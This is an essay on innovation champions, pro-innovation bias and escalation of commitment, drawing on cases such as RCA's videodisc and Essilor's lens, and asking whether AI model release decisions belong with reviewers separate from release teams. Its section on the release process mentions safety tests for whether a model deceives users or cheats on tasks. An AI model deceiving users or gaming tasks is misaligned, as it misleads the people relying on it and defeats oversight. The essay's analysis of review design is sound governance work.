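# Innovation champions and the separation of AI deployment review from release teams

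## Innovation champions, pro-innovation bias and AI release decisions

An innovation champion is a person inside an organisation who commits to a new idea and persuades others to back it, often going far beyond any formal duty. Since the 1960s, management researchers have credited champions with getting new products built at all. Some also suspect that champions are poor judges of their own ideas, because someone that committed may not see what is wrong with them. Companies that develop AI models face a version of this problem each time they decide whether a finished model is safe enough to put into use, because the people who know the model best have usually spent months trying to release it. This raises the question of whether someone else should make that decision.

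A deployment review is an assessment of whether a model is safe enough to use. The reviewers can be company staff who do not answer to the people pushing the release (separate review), specialists within the teams that build the model (embedded review), or people outside the company (external review). Advocates of taking the judgement away from the release's backers sometimes draw on research into how innovations spread, especially the work of Everett Rogers, the American sociologist who did most to popularise the field. Rogers did describe a "pro-innovation bias", but he was mostly criticising other researchers in his field for it.

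### Diffusion theory and the champion

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) defines diffusion as the process by which an innovation spreads through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation is anything that seems new to its potential adopters, the people or organisations that might take it up. Newness brings uncertainty, so people look for information, often from peers who have already tried the innovation.

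Good ideas can spread very slowly. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. One reason Rogers gives for the delay is that rival remedies, which did not work, each had champions too.

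Organisations adopt innovations differently from individuals. In an earlier edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) split the organisational process into five stages. The first is agenda-setting, when someone notices a gap between how the organisation performs and how it should, or (more often, he thought) comes across an innovation and then finds a problem for it. In the matching stage, members consider whether the problem and the innovation fit, and the organisation decides to adopt or reject. If it adopts, it then alters the innovation and its own structure to suit each other, which Rogers called redefining and restructuring. In the clarifying stage, wider use teaches people what the innovation does, including its side effects. By the last stage, routinizing, people no longer think of it as an innovation.

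Rogers had only about a dozen studies to support this sequence. The best support came from a study of three innovations in eighteen American cities and counties, where the stages mostly occurred in the expected order if the innovation came from outside the organisation but overlapped if it began inside. A chapter in the National Academies' *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991) likewise judged his basic model robust for individuals but inadequate for organisations. An AI developer's new model begins inside the organisation, so the stages can describe its release only roughly.

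In December 1974 Santa Clara County in California opened Dial-A-Ride, a bus service that passengers booked by telephone, to all of its roughly 1.2 million residents at once. About 50,000 calls came in on the first day of full service and overloaded the telephone system. The county needed at least 210 vehicles to meet the promised waiting time but had fewer than 75 on any given day. It closed nearly all of the service the following May, after a court told it to end the service or start buying out the local taxi firms. Rogers uses the case to show what happens when an organisation rushes the clarifying stage. But the county's transport planners had recommended a gradual start, and the board of supervisors overruled them because it did not want to tell taxpayers in the rest of the county to wait.

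Rogers's stages describe what an organisation does with an innovation, while the American philosopher Donald Schön was interested in who promotes it. His article *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963), in the *Harvard Business Review*, examined inventors' trouble selling truly new products to the US military, and resistance to innovation in military and business organisations more broadly. His best-known line is that "the new idea either finds a champion or dies". Schön's champions regard the idea as their own and promote it as a cause, "far beyond the requirements of their job". On this view, organisations normally resist new ideas, and it takes someone unreasonably attached to an idea to overcome that resistance. The champion's work is therefore mainly to win the decision to adopt and then to keep money and people on the project.

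Early studies, reviewed in *Towards a deeper understanding of how champions influence the allocation of resources* (Rutten, Doree and Halman, 2019), supported Schön. Project SAPPHO, a 1974 study of 43 pairs of innovations, compared successes with failures and found that having a champion was associated with commercial success. A study of 45 NASA innovations from the same year found that, once a product had passed its technical tests, having a champion made the organisation more likely to pay to start marketing it. The evidence from construction is less consistent. Several researchers found champions on innovative projects but studied no other projects, so their findings cannot show that less innovative projects lacked champions. Among statistical comparisons, a study of ten projects in the United States found a positive link between champions and innovativeness, but a study of 32 projects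 in Singapore found no significant link.

Rutten and colleagues interviewed people from 17 firms involved in two Dutch building innovations, and concluded that firms' willingness to commit resources depended less on whether there was a champion than on how much enthusiasm and confidence the champion expressed. They tentatively suggest that this confidence raised the firms' expectations of how fast customers would adopt the innovations. Two cases aren't enough to establish this mechanism, but if it is right, decision-makers were treating the champion's belief as a kind of evidence.

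Researchers disagree on who counts as a champion. In *Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations* (2018), Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues reviewed 85 articles and found that some writers exclude managers while others look for champions near the top. This matters at an AI developer, where the strongest advocate of a release may be the chief executive. Descriptions of champions' traits are more consistent: 20 of the articles mention enthusiasm, 16 great confidence in one's mission and abilities, and 13 a willingness to take risks. Reibenspiess and colleagues also note a lack of research on champions' negative characteristics, such as narcissism. The literature thus tends to favor champions, a bias close to the one Rogers had criticized in his own field.

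### What Rogers meant by pro-innovation bias

Rogers first raised pro-innovation bias in a 1971 book with F. Floyd Shoemaker, and by 1983 he ranked it among the most serious shortcomings of diffusion research. The bias is the implication, in most diffusion studies, that every member of a social system should adopt the innovation, that adoption should go faster, and that nobody should reject the innovation or rework it for their own use. Researchers seldom stated this assumption outright, which Rogers thought made it more dangerous.

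He attributes the bias largely to money and visibility. Agencies that promoted innovations paid for much of the research and might later hire the researchers' students. Successful innovations were also easier to study because they left adopters to interview, while failed ones left very little. Researchers who could choose their own subjects tended to pick fast-moving innovations because those looked interesting. The field's founding study, from 1943, also played a part. It dealt with hybrid corn in Iowa, which was profitable for every farmer in the study, an advantage most later innovations lacked.

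Rogers said that the agencies promoting innovations also had a pro-innovation bias, which he found understandable given their business. He objected that researchers had picked it up from their sponsors. As a result, far more was known about adoption than about rejection, and far more about continued use than about stopping use. The consequences of innovations were studied least. In the last careful count, made in 1968, only 38 of nearly 1,500 publications dealt with how an innovation affected the people who adopted it.

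In one of the exceptions, missionaries in Australia gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people. Only men had owned stone axes, and women and children had by custom borrowed them from male relatives. The missionaries gave the new axes to men, women and children alike, and elders often had to borrow from people who had once deferred to them. Trading rituals declined and the social order broke down. In Rogers's reading, the missionaries correctly foresaw how people would use the axe but not what it would mean to them. He generalised from such cases that an innovation's undesirable effects tend to be indirect and unanticipated, while its benefits are usually direct and expected. If so, promoters could miss harms even without being enthusiastic, because the benefits are easier to see in advance.

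His proposed remedies included comparing failed innovations with successful ones and accepting that people who reject an innovation may have good reasons. He also wanted researchers to examine how people decide that an innovation should spread.

### From biased researchers to blinded champions

A project at the Hanken School of Economics in Finland, "Beyond the pro-innovation bias", helped extend the charge of pro-innovation bias from researchers towards practitioners. Its description, *Hanken - Beyond the pro-innovation bias* (2010), still attributes the assumption that "innovation is good" to innovation research, but adds that this assumption limits how well decision makers and change agents (people who promote innovations professionally) can anticipate harm. On this account, researchers neglect undesirable consequences, so practitioners get little guidance about them and people suffer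 unnecessarily.

Popular definitions of the bias now include the idea that an innovation's champion may favour it so strongly that he or she misses its weaknesses and keeps promoting it, and they attribute this idea to the Hanken project. This is a claim about individual psychology rather than about what a field studies. Either problem can occur without the other, since practitioners may notice harms that their field neglects, and a champion may miss harms even in a field devoted to studying them. The claim about champions may well be true, and Rutten and colleagues cite later work suggesting that champions sometimes ignore important negative information, but it needs to be supported by evidence about how committed people handle bad news.

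The Hanken researchers did measure how rarely innovation research examines undesirable consequences. In 2009 Sveiby, Gripenberg and colleagues, in *Unintended and Undesirable Consequences of Innovation*, searched EBSCO, a large database of academic journals, for articles that had "innovation" in the title and studied undesirable consequences. They found 26, which they put at about 1 in 1,000. They also asked authors to rank possible reasons for the shortage, and the top answers were pro-innovation bias among researchers and the vested interests of funders. These rankings are informed opinion. To check the count, Sveiby, Gripenberg and Segercrantz (2012), in *The Unintended and Undesirable Consequences*, ran a second search in the five most influential journals of innovation studies and read the field's six most influential handbooks.

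The same group reported that the proportion had not changed since the 1960s, but the evidence for this is weak. Gripenberg, Sveiby and Segercrantz (2012), in *Challenging the Innovation Paradigm*, compare their figure with Rogers's, which they give as 0.2 percent of innovation research articles addressing consequences. But Rogers's count of 38 out of nearly 1,500 is about 2.5 percent. The smaller number probably comes from a table in the same book that sorts 6,811 research findings, not articles, by type. Rogers was also counting diffusion studies, while the Hanken group counted anything with "innovation" in its title. Their denominator is unclear too, because 26 articles at 1 in 1,000 implies a total of about 26,000, but they say that searches for "innovation" return hundreds of thousands.

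A title search also misses people who study harm without calling its source an innovation. The Hanken researchers made this part of their argument, saying that biologists, doctors and environmental scientists examine such consequences but innovation scholars do not read their work. Even so, no version of the count exceeds 3 percent, so the neglect looks real, whatever its exact size.

### How a model gets from training to release

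Rogers wanted people to study the decision about whether an innovation should spread at all, and a model release is one such decision. AI developers have different published rules, but the large ones follow a broadly similar order of events.

A model first goes through a long training run in which it learns to predict text, and usually images and computer code. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Engineers save versions along the way, and testers often start with these because waiting for the final version would leave them too little time. However, results from an early version may not hold for the one that is released.

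Staff usually start using the model before customers do, for instance to write code or run experiments, and this is already a sort of deployment. A model that can act on the company's own systems can damage them before any outsider has seen it, so a review that begins only at the public launch is late.

Capability tests measure what the model can do when testers try hard to get it to do something, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safety tests look at how it tends to behave, such as whether it goes along with harmful requests, deceives users or cheats on tasks. Some of this testing is red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model to make it misbehave. Capability testers who give up early will report that the model cannot do things it can do, which makes it look less dangerous than it is.

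If the results are worrying, the developer adds safeguards. These include more training in refusal, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, account monitoring, and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). Testers should then attack the model again with the safeguards in place. Large developers publish a safety framework, which sets rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need.

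Senior executives then typically decide what to do, after seeing the test results and a recommendation. They can release the model, restrict it to selected users, delay it or withhold it. A stopping rule, which sets in advance the result that would halt the release, would limit some of their discretion, provided the result is clear enough for the rule to apply. At or around launch, the developer publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. Most outsiders therefore learn about the tests after the decision has been made.

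The release team includes everyone whose task or success depends on the model going out: the researchers who trained it, the product managers and engineers with a launch date, and often executives who answer to investors and watch what rivals ship. Not all of them are champions in Schön's sense, because some are driven by a deadline rather than belief in the model. A believer who cannot see a fault and a manager who sees it and ships anyway may make the same recommendation, but having someone new look at the model helps only with the believer. To stop the manager, a reviewer needs the power to delay, which the Santa Clara planners lacked.

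Most of the testers work for the developer too, on its evaluation, safety and security teams. Contractors, government institutes and non-profit groups test some models before release, usually for a limited time and with whatever access the developer grants. The same company pays the in-house testers and the release team, and the testers may own shares in it. They can also become attached to their own work, as champions do. A safety researcher who has spent months building a model's filters may be as slow as any product manager to accept that the filters miss some of what they should block.

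## How a champion's conviction hides faults from a group

The French management researcher Isabelle Royer opens *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* (2003) with the American electronics company RCA, which kept spending on a product long after it had reasons to stop. The product, SelectaVision, was a machine that played films on a television set from grooved plastic discs. Some experts already thought the phonograph-like technology obsolete when RCA built its first prototype in 1970. By 1977 videocassette recorders were getting better and, according to Royer, every competitor had abandoned videodiscs. RCA launched SelectaVision in 1981 anyway. Buyers were lukewarm, but the company kept developing new models and adding factory capacity. In April 1984 it announced that it would stop making the machine, on which it had lost about $580 million.

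Royer attributes such failures to managers' sincere belief in bad projects rather than to incompetence or bureaucracy. She thinks this belief usually starts with a champion and spreads until most of the organisation shares it, which she calls collective belief. She opens with RCA as an illustration, but her evidence comes from two French companies whose documents and staff she studied for two years. The article's Spanish edition, *Por qué es tan difícil matar un mal proyecto*, contains the full evidence.

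### A lens and a paper filler

Essilor, the world's largest maker of corrective lenses, began the project in the summer of 1979, when a researcher offered to make a lens from a new composite of glass and plastic. The composite was light, reacted to sunlight and was hard to scratch or break. The research manager ordered a test lens and had it two days later. The chief executive helped pick the managers who would oversee the work, many of whom had worked together on Varilux, the progressive lens that was Essilor's great success. The director of research and manufacturing asked whether the product was viable, but colleagues ignored him because he was "always sceptical". Nobody commissioned a market study, and Essilor used its other products as a guide to forecast sales of about 40 million lenses a year by 1985.

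The first bad news came in September 1980, when Corning, which supplied the glass, was struggling to pass the American regulator's breakage test. Without the American market, the forecast fell to 10 million. Tests in January 1981 showed that the lens tended to crack when an optician mounted it in a frame. Production then turned out to cost twice what Essilor had planned, which made the lens up to six times as expensive as an ordinary one. Essilor launched it in June 1982 and expected to sell 200,000 by the end of the year, but sold only 20,000. The layers also separated, as some people had feared from the start.

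A second version in 1985 had the same fault. A modified material fixed it in 1986, but the lens was still hard to mount, and the company told its researchers to solve that before it would commit to a third version. A year later they hadn't, but the head of research persuaded the executive committee to launch anyway. No one with authority over the research recommended giving up until 1989, when retirements and a reorganisation brought in four new managers. Senior management refused but ordered a proper evaluation, which put potential sales at 1.5 million a year even if every quality problem were solved. Essilor stopped the research in September 1990, almost ten years after the first warnings. The lens had cost it 300 million francs, more than $50 million.

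Lafarge, a maker of building materials, had a similar experience with gypsum crystals, which it hoped to sell from 1985 onwards as a replacement for the ground minerals in paper and paint. In trials at the paper company Aussedat Rey, the crystals clogged some machines, and the product was too dilute to be cheap. One trial in December 1987 was a technical success, and unofficial sales estimates jumped from 400 million francs a year to 1 billion. Yet Lafarge's own projections suggested that the paper filler would probably not pay for itself without companion products for paint and plastics, which were all still in the laboratory.

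In late 1988 Lafarge's senior managers set a stopping rule of sorts when they agreed to pay for a factory only if the team first verified the process in a pilot plant and confirmed the product's quality and its acceptance by customers. A more concentrated version of the filler then failed its test, and Aussedat Rey kept postponing new tests. The managers released the money anyway after project members gave a presentation. The factory opened in September 1990 and stood idle because Lafarge had nothing ready to make in it. By the time the company sold it in early 1992, the project had lasted seven years and cost 150 million francs, nearly $30 million. Lafarge's executives later admitted to Royer that they had not followed their own criteria, even though the criteria were vague enough to satisfy easily.

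### From one believer to a whole company

Royer sees the same sequence in both companies. A champion is certain about a project, often because of a hunch. Colleagues come to share that certainty, faster if the champion has a good reputation and many contacts, and it eventually spreads to people who have never met the champion and know little about the project. Two members of the Lafarge project admitted that they couldn't assess the product's potential and had taken a champion's word for it. Rutten and colleagues suspected that much the same happened in Dutch building firms.

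People also believed in the lens because they had different hopes that depended on it working. Some at Essilor hoped it would eliminate the competition, while others hoped it would save jobs in the glass-lens factories. Some executives wanted it to unite the company, which had been formed by the merger of a glass-lens maker and a plastic-lens maker.

People with doubts then stopped voicing them. When Lafarge's new manager of mineral fillers raised the unsolved technical problems, colleagues kept reminding him that he came from a consumer-products company and had no industrial experience. He stopped asking questions and eventually resigned. An Essilor manager began to have doubts after the poor sales of 1982 but kept them private because everyone else seemed sure, and soon forgot them. Such silence makes a group look more unanimous than it is, which gives the next person with doubts a reason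 to distrust their own judgment.

With nobody arguing the other side, it was easy to read bad results as delays. Essilor managers blamed the weak sales on the separating layers, which they expected to fix soon, although most people in the market had never heard of that problem. They also remembered that Varilux had sold slowly at first. Varilux also complicates Royer's account, because Essilor had launched it without an initial market study, out of enthusiasm for the technology, and it succeeded. Nobody in 1982 could therefore have judged from strong belief and slow early sales whether this project would succeed or fail, and the failed tests were a much better guide.

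Believers in the lens also relaxed its tests. To keep to its launch date, Essilor cut a durability trial from two years to six months. It didn't specify how scratch-resistant the lens had to be until 1990, eight years after the launch. Without a clear standard, test results are ambiguous, and people who already believe in a project can take ambiguous results as encouragement. Relaxing the tests seems to me the most damaging step in the sequence, since a mistaken belief can survive for years if nobody runs the test that would correct it.

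Two cases chosen because they failed can't show how often a champion's conviction hides faults from a group. Staff at both companies also gave their accounts afterwards, when it was easier to say that everyone had believed in the project than to admit having been afraid to object. Some of the testimony doesn't fit the idea that people couldn't see the faults. One Lafarge manager knew that the decision to build the factory was probably premature, but kept quiet because he was eager to get on with the project.

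### RCA from the inside

The business historian Margaret Graham began studying RCA's videodisc from inside the company in 1976, five years before the launch, and interviewed more than forty people. Her book, *The Business of Research* (1986), contradicts Royer's claim that RCA's competitors had abandoned the videodisc by 1977. That year the Japan Victor Corporation showed RCA a rival disc that looked simpler to make, and in December 1978 Philips and MCA began selling a laser-disc player in the United States. So RCA's persistence looked less eccentric at the time than it does in Royer's summary.

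The early years resemble collective belief. Richard Sonnenfeldt took charge of the project in 1974 and asked the laboratories for every disc they had. As he recalls in *VIDEODISK*, a chapter of his autobiography, fewer than a dozen out of hundreds played at all, and none lasted the half-hour researchers had claimed. The stylus was supposed to last a thousand hours but routinely failed in under ten. Laboratory executives had nevertheless been talking of reaching the market in two years. When Sonnenfeldt showed the failures to Robert Sarnoff, the chief executive, Sarnoff asked whether he was just another engineer who wanted to keep his toys forever. Sonnenfeldt's account vindicates him, but Graham also records serious faults in the discs, including some that the factory's tests had missed.

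Besides believing in their discs, the researchers needed a big product of their own to justify the laboratories' existence. RCA had pulled out of computers in 1971, when 40 percent of the research centre's staff were working in support of that business, and the laboratories' budget was insecure for years afterwards. Graham concludes that this need made the researchers unreliable judges of competing technologies. It would have done so even if they had seen the faults in their discs clearly.

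Edgar Griffiths, who was running RCA by the time of the launch, was sceptical of the videodisc. He had become chief executive in 1976, disliked risk and had called it a "turkey", according to Sonnenfeldt. That November he had RCA's senior executives vote on whether to continue the project. Twelve voted for it, one voted against and five abstained. In July 1977 Griffiths stopped all preparations for production and sent the project back to the laboratories. Engineers there replaced the fragile coated disc with a much simpler one and largely solved the technical problems.

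At the end of 1978, an article in *Fortune* magazine criticised Griffiths for failing to turn research into products. Within days, Sonnenfeldt writes, Griffiths decided on a national launch. He passed over Sonnenfeldt's plan to spend about $40 million testing demand in a limited number of shops first. Graham thinks the article was only the last of several pressures on Griffiths. Sonnenfeldt left the project, and Griffiths handed it to Roy Pollack, who had cast the only vote against it.

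RCA launched its disc player on untested assumptions, among them that recorders would stay expensive and that people would rather own films than rent them. Graham found no open discussion of what RCA would do if these were wrong. But outsiders were optimistic too, so it is hard to blame the launch on a champion's blindness. *Business Week* called RCA's system the clear favourite, and most experts expected disc players to hurt sales of tape machines. Instead, the price of a recorder fell from about $1,000 to as little as $300, as Koepp reported in *Slipped Disc* (1984), and shops began renting out tapes for a couple of dollars. RCA sold 550,000 players in three years. Independent reviewers who held the same view of the market as *Business Week* would probably have approved the launch.

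### The exit champion

Royer recommends putting some sceptics on a project team from the start, replacing some of the decision-makers as the work goes on, and setting clear criteria for each stage. Her best-known proposal is the "exit champion", a manager willing to argue for ending a project. Unlike a devil's advocate, who only has to raise questions, an exit champion looks for hard evidence, gets the believers to agree on how to judge it, and acts on the result.

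In both of Royer's cases, a manager new to his post ended the project. At Essilor he was the head of research, and at Lafarge he was a director of operations who had replaced a champion in poor health. Unlike the earlier doubters, each had been with his company for years and had the respect of senior management. Neither had orders to kill the project, and both failed at the first attempt. Colleagues questioned their motives and called them villains or destroyers of dreams. Team members later told Royer that the projects might have continued for months or even years without them.

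She also argues that an exit champion has to be directly involved in the project, because believers can easily dismiss criticism from another department as uninformed or as office rivalry. If she is right, embedded review has an advantage over separate review. But neither of her cases included a reviewer from another department, so they don't test this claim. Both her exit champions were new to the project and already trusted in the company, and a separate reviewer could be too.

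Companies may not be able to create exit champions on purpose. *The most expensive mistake is not the error, it is continuing it*, an article from Copenhagen Business School Executive Education, presents Royer as recommending that companies appoint exit champions with the authority to halt projects. Royer's own advice is more cautious. The exit champions she studied took on the role themselves, and she mainly asks senior managers to recognise and protect such people and to welcome opposition. Essilor and Lafarge got their exit champions by luck, through retirement and illness, after spending most of the money.

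Opposing an innovation is also unpleasant. *Arrêter un projet d'innovation* (Knockaert and Grima, 2026) studied a human-resources director who opposed one in his own organisation. He used as wide a range of tactics as champions do, needed allies, and suffered heavy emotional strain from the conflict between his personal and professional roles. This is one person's experience, but it matches what Royer heard from the people she studied.

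### Studies of how projects end

Lechler and Thomas (2015), in *Examining new product development project termination decision quality at the portfolio level*, studied 150 decisions to end projects in 40 research and development units of German pharmaceutical companies. Units made better decisions when they had formal criteria and decision committees, but harmful advocacy by executives worsened decisions more than these procedures improved them. Lechler and Thomas conclude that companies should use such procedures but can't rely on them alone.

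This is the most useful field result for designing a deployment review, since a safety framework and a committee are formal procedures of this kind. However, the researchers fitted a statistical model of assumed causes to their data, which can show that the data are consistent with those causes but can't prove them. Calling the advocacy "dysfunctional" also assumes part of the conclusion.

In *Advocacy, Performance, and Threshold Influences on Decisions to Terminate New Product Development*, Green, Welsh and Dehler (2003) followed 80 new projects through four rounds of data collection and used survival analysis to estimate what made a project more or less likely to end as time passed. Termination was related to how people judged the project's performance, but also to advocacy and to thresholds, meaning how badly a project had to do before someone ended it. Where thresholds differ, one project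 can be ended while another with equally poor results continues. The finding supports the view that ending a project is partly a contest between advocates, but it doesn't show whether the advocates believed what they were saying.

*Dangerous Champions of IT Innovation* (Gogan, Conboy and Weiss, 2020) describes five senior executives, two from published teaching cases and three from the authors' own fieldwork, who were as persuasive as good champions but put their organisations at serious risk. One ran the catering at a new football stadium in Lisbon in 2003 and decided that fans could pay only with a new electronic card. Construction delays left no time to test the system fully. At the opening match, on a very hot day, an antenna overheated, the system became extremely slow, and the tills had no entry for bottled water.

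Gogan and colleagues explain most of this by gaps in knowledge and attention. Their champions focused on distant benefits and didn't know enough about the technology to see the immediate risks. Unlike a belief that resists evidence, such gaps can be corrected, as one of their cases shows. The chief executive of an American physicians' group had agreed to pay a software company for each insurance claim its untried AI system checked, and to give the company the claims data it needed to build the system. A newly hired middle manager updated a résumé in case the meeting went badly, then warned him. The chief executive listened and renegotiated so that the group would owe nothing until the software was consistently 95 percent accurate.

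Another of their subjects, the chief information officer of a company with more than 20,000 technology staff, more closely resembles Royer's believers. He introduced a new method of organising software development although an internal evaluation had clearly favoured the existing one. Most performance measures got worse in the first six months, and within a year 14 percent of clients had left. He responded by trying another method, then another, and finally AI. Gogan and colleagues picked their five cases as examples of danger, so the cases don't show how common either type is among champions.

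### What champions contribute

Organisations that got rid of their champions would also lose people who are good at building commitment. Gogan and colleagues summarise the best-known comparison, a 1990 study by Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins that matched 25 champions of successful technology projects with 25 equally knowledgeable colleagues on the same projects. The champions inspired people more and used a wider range of persuasion tactics. They tied the innovation to larger principles and gave it emotional meaning, which helped build commitment. But every project in the study had succeeded, so it can't show whether champions make success more likely. The same tactics would make a bad project harder to oppose, because an objector would seem to be attacking the principle as well.

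Stephen Markham and Lynda Aiman-Smith reported in 2001 that champions were as likely to back innovations that failed as ones that succeeded. This seems to conflict with Project SAPPHO, which linked champions to commercial success. Both findings could be true if champions save projects of every kind from cancellation, so that a company with champions launches more successes and more failures. If so, getting rid of champions would be a mistake, and so would treating their enthusiasm as evidence that a product is good.

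Persistence can also be reasonable. Researchers call it escalation of commitment when people continue a course of action after the evidence favors stopping, but it is often unclear at the time whether it does. Thornton Bradshaw, who took over RCA in 1981, defended the videodisc in an interview with the *New York Times*. He said that recorders were selling poorly when he arrived and that the signs against the disc had become stronger only in the previous two years (Salmans, *RCA Defends Timing of Videodisk Canceling*, 1984). Analysts thought he should have stopped sooner. Graham thinks that RCA's wavering did much of the damage. She suggests that a firm decision to launch in 1976 might have turned out differently, and argues that no system can replace a committed leader. Her argument is hard to accept in full because RCA had no disc it could mass-produce in 1976.

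Nicholas Berente of the University of Notre Dame and his co-authors reviewed hundreds of papers on failing technology projects and identified four standards people use to justify continuing: economics, the wish to innovate or be first, trust in engineers to solve problems, and respect for rules and decision rights (Zulkey, *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*, 2023). Denver's new airport opened in 1995 at three times its original budget, and by some of these standards the city was right to keep paying for it. The standards are a good reason not to assume that everyone who persists is deluded, but they are a weaker defence of the decisions themselves. Almost any project will look justified by at least one of the four, and being first may be worth much more to the people running a project than to those who bear its risks.

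### Conviction, politics and selection

The field evidence shows fairly well that advocacy keeps weak projects alive, but it is much less clear that the advocates fail to see the weaknesses. Royer's interviews are the best evidence that they do. Managers at both companies described their own blindness, and the Essilor manager who forgot his doubts is a convincing example. But the German and American studies measured advocacy and decisions, and in such data an ambitious executive can look the same as a sincere one.

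Fear can produce the same silence as belief. According to CBS Executive Education, when leaders treat information as a political weapon, staff learn that it is safer to say nothing. Doctors in Sweden who warned about the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, whose operations contributed to patients' deaths, faced police reports and threats of dismissal. An outsider who saw only that few people were objecting could easily have mistaken intimidation for agreement.

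Schön's champion fights the organisation's resistance, but Bertels, Mithani and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Champions of Early-Stage Project Proposals and the Institutionalisation of Organisational Inertia*, found that champions gave weaker support to teams whose proposals were likely to meet resistance, which made those proposals even less likely to get funding. The study used project proposals by executive MBA students across 78 large organisations and looked at the stage when employees first ask for money. Students' proposals may not be typical, and champions may behave differently later on. Still, if champions tend to pick projects that the organisation already likes, some of the agreement around a project was there before the champion said anything. Essilor was proud of its research and Lafarge wanted to prove that it could grow without buying other companies, so both were ready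 to believe in their projects.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary belief while holding careers, office politics and the choice of project constant. Companies can't easily do that with real products, but laboratory experiments can come closer. Even in the laboratory, senior executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing products (*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997).

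## The case for a separate reviewer and the experiments that test it

If people who believe in a model misread bad news about it, more testing may not help, because they will misread the extra results too. So someone who isn't committed to the release should decide whether to go ahead with it. This argument for separate review doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest, and it applies even to a release team that wants above all to avoid harm. Experiments can test whether people who chose a project tend to stay with it when the evidence favours stopping, and whether newcomers who see the same evidence are more willing to stop, as the argument implies.

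The psychologist Barry Staw began this line of research in 1976. His participants played the financial vice-president of a company. Some chose which of two divisions to invest in, and others inherited that choice. They then learned that the chosen division had done worse than the other, and had more money to divide between the two. Participants who had made the first choice put more into the failing division than those who had inherited it. Staw thought they were trying to justify themselves, since further investment might still prove the first choice right. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) describes the remedy researchers drew from this, which is to have different people make the first and second decisions.

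Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin point out in *Stuck in the Past* (2006) that most experiments of this kind lacked a clear right answer. Participants didn't know how much further investment would earn, so putting more money into a struggling division could have been a reasonable bet.

### Five remedies tried on executives

The executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* had less excuse for keeping a failing product. The product in their case was already on the market, and all 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to drop it. Between 45 and 100 percent of the executives kept it, depending on the version of the experiment.

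The researchers tested five decision aids. Better information did little to reduce the bias. Having executives set their own stopping rule at launch didn't help much either, and some ignored the rule. Executives did better if they committed at launch to a rule the researchers had fixed. Bringing in a new person to make the later decision worked best, though only by a small margin. The benefit of a new decision-maker fits Royer's two cases, where managers new to their posts ended the projects. But no aid brought commitment down to the level of the control group, in which 27 of 41 people dropped the product.

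This is good evidence for separate review, especially because the participants were senior executives rather than students, and nearly as good evidence for a stopping rule written by someone other than the decision-maker. A developer's safety framework is an imposed rule for a release team that had no part in writing it, but it is closer to a self-imposed rule for the executives who approved it and can amend it.

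About a third of the control group also kept a product that every expert would have dropped. Some of the error therefore seems to have little to do with commitment, and a new decision-maker could be just as likely to make it.

### Belief without responsibility

The 1997 study did not show why a new person did better. A newcomer has no earlier decision to defend, and usually also lacks the favourable belief that led to it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, tried to separate these explanations.

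They describe three paths from an early decision to a later mistake. In decision involvement inertia, the manager understands the bad news but continues anyway, perhaps to save face. In decision involvement distortion, the manager misreads the news because he or she made the first decision. In belief inertia distortion, or belief inertia for short, the manager misreads the news because of a favourable belief, and would do so whoever had made the first decision. Replacing the manager should deal with face-saving and with any misreading caused by responsibility for the first decision. It deals with belief inertia only if the replacement doesn't already share the belief.

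The experiment had 142 participants, about two-thirds of them MBA students and the rest mid-level managers. They read about the Quality Valve Company, which was considering spending $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved emissions valve for large trucks. An analyst's report gave favourable forecasts and estimated how much each uncertainty mattered to the product's financial success: 70 percent for market share, 22 percent for the main competitor's response and 8 percent for market growth.

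Some participants made the launch decision themselves, knowing that a success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and then became the valve's brand manager. For the others, a boss made the decision. These participants gave only anonymous opinions about the valve's prospects, spent the next two years (in the story) on a different project, and then came back to help reassess it.

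Everyone then saw the product's results. The market had grown faster than forecast, and the sales force was happy, but market share was far too low because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The analyst's new forecast valued the product at much less than the guaranteed cash from dropping it and selling the equipment. The researchers excluded 12 people who had decided against the launch or whose own forecasts implied that they would have. Of the remaining 130 participants, 68 (52 percent) stayed with the valve.

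People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, as in earlier experiments. But this effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12) once the researchers controlled for what participants now believed about the valve's prospects. The researchers also found no difference in how the two groups revised their beliefs. Both gave too much weight to their initial favourable belief.

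The researchers could trace where this happened. In their model, a manager's overall belief is the sum of his or her views of each market factor, weighted by the importance the manager gives each one. News about market share should be combined only with the manager's earlier view of market share, not with general enthusiasm for the product. But people who began with a higher opinion of the whole venture took a more favorable view of its market share and of market growth after the news arrived. Their initial opinion had no such effect on their view of the competitor's response, about which they had received no news.

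Participants also tended to give a factor less weight when news about it disappointed them, although nothing in the new information supported this. A release team might do the same after a failed safety test by concluding that the test had never measured anything important. Finally, participants counted their initial optimism about the venture twice in their overall verdicts, once directly and once through its influence on their updated views of the venture's parts.

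A separate role may therefore make little difference if the reviewer has read the same hopeful reports as the release team and reached the same conclusion. The low-involvement participants were in a similar position. They hadn't launched the valve and their careers didn't depend on it, but they had formed a good opinion of it early.

The study is better evidence that belief matters than that responsibility doesn't. Controlling for beliefs barely changed the estimated effect of involvement, which fell from 0.85 to 0.80 on the scale of the statistical model. Such figures aren't strictly comparable between models, but 0.80 still means that involved participants had about twice the odds of continuing as others with the same beliefs. The estimate is very imprecise, though, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to about six times higher.

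It was also a single laboratory study, and all its participants had some involvement because the researchers had to ask for their beliefs before the launch. In a separate check, people in the low-involvement condition rated their responsibility for the launch at an average of 5.1 on a nine-point scale, against 7.2 in the high-involvement condition. The study therefore compared high responsibility with moderate responsibility.

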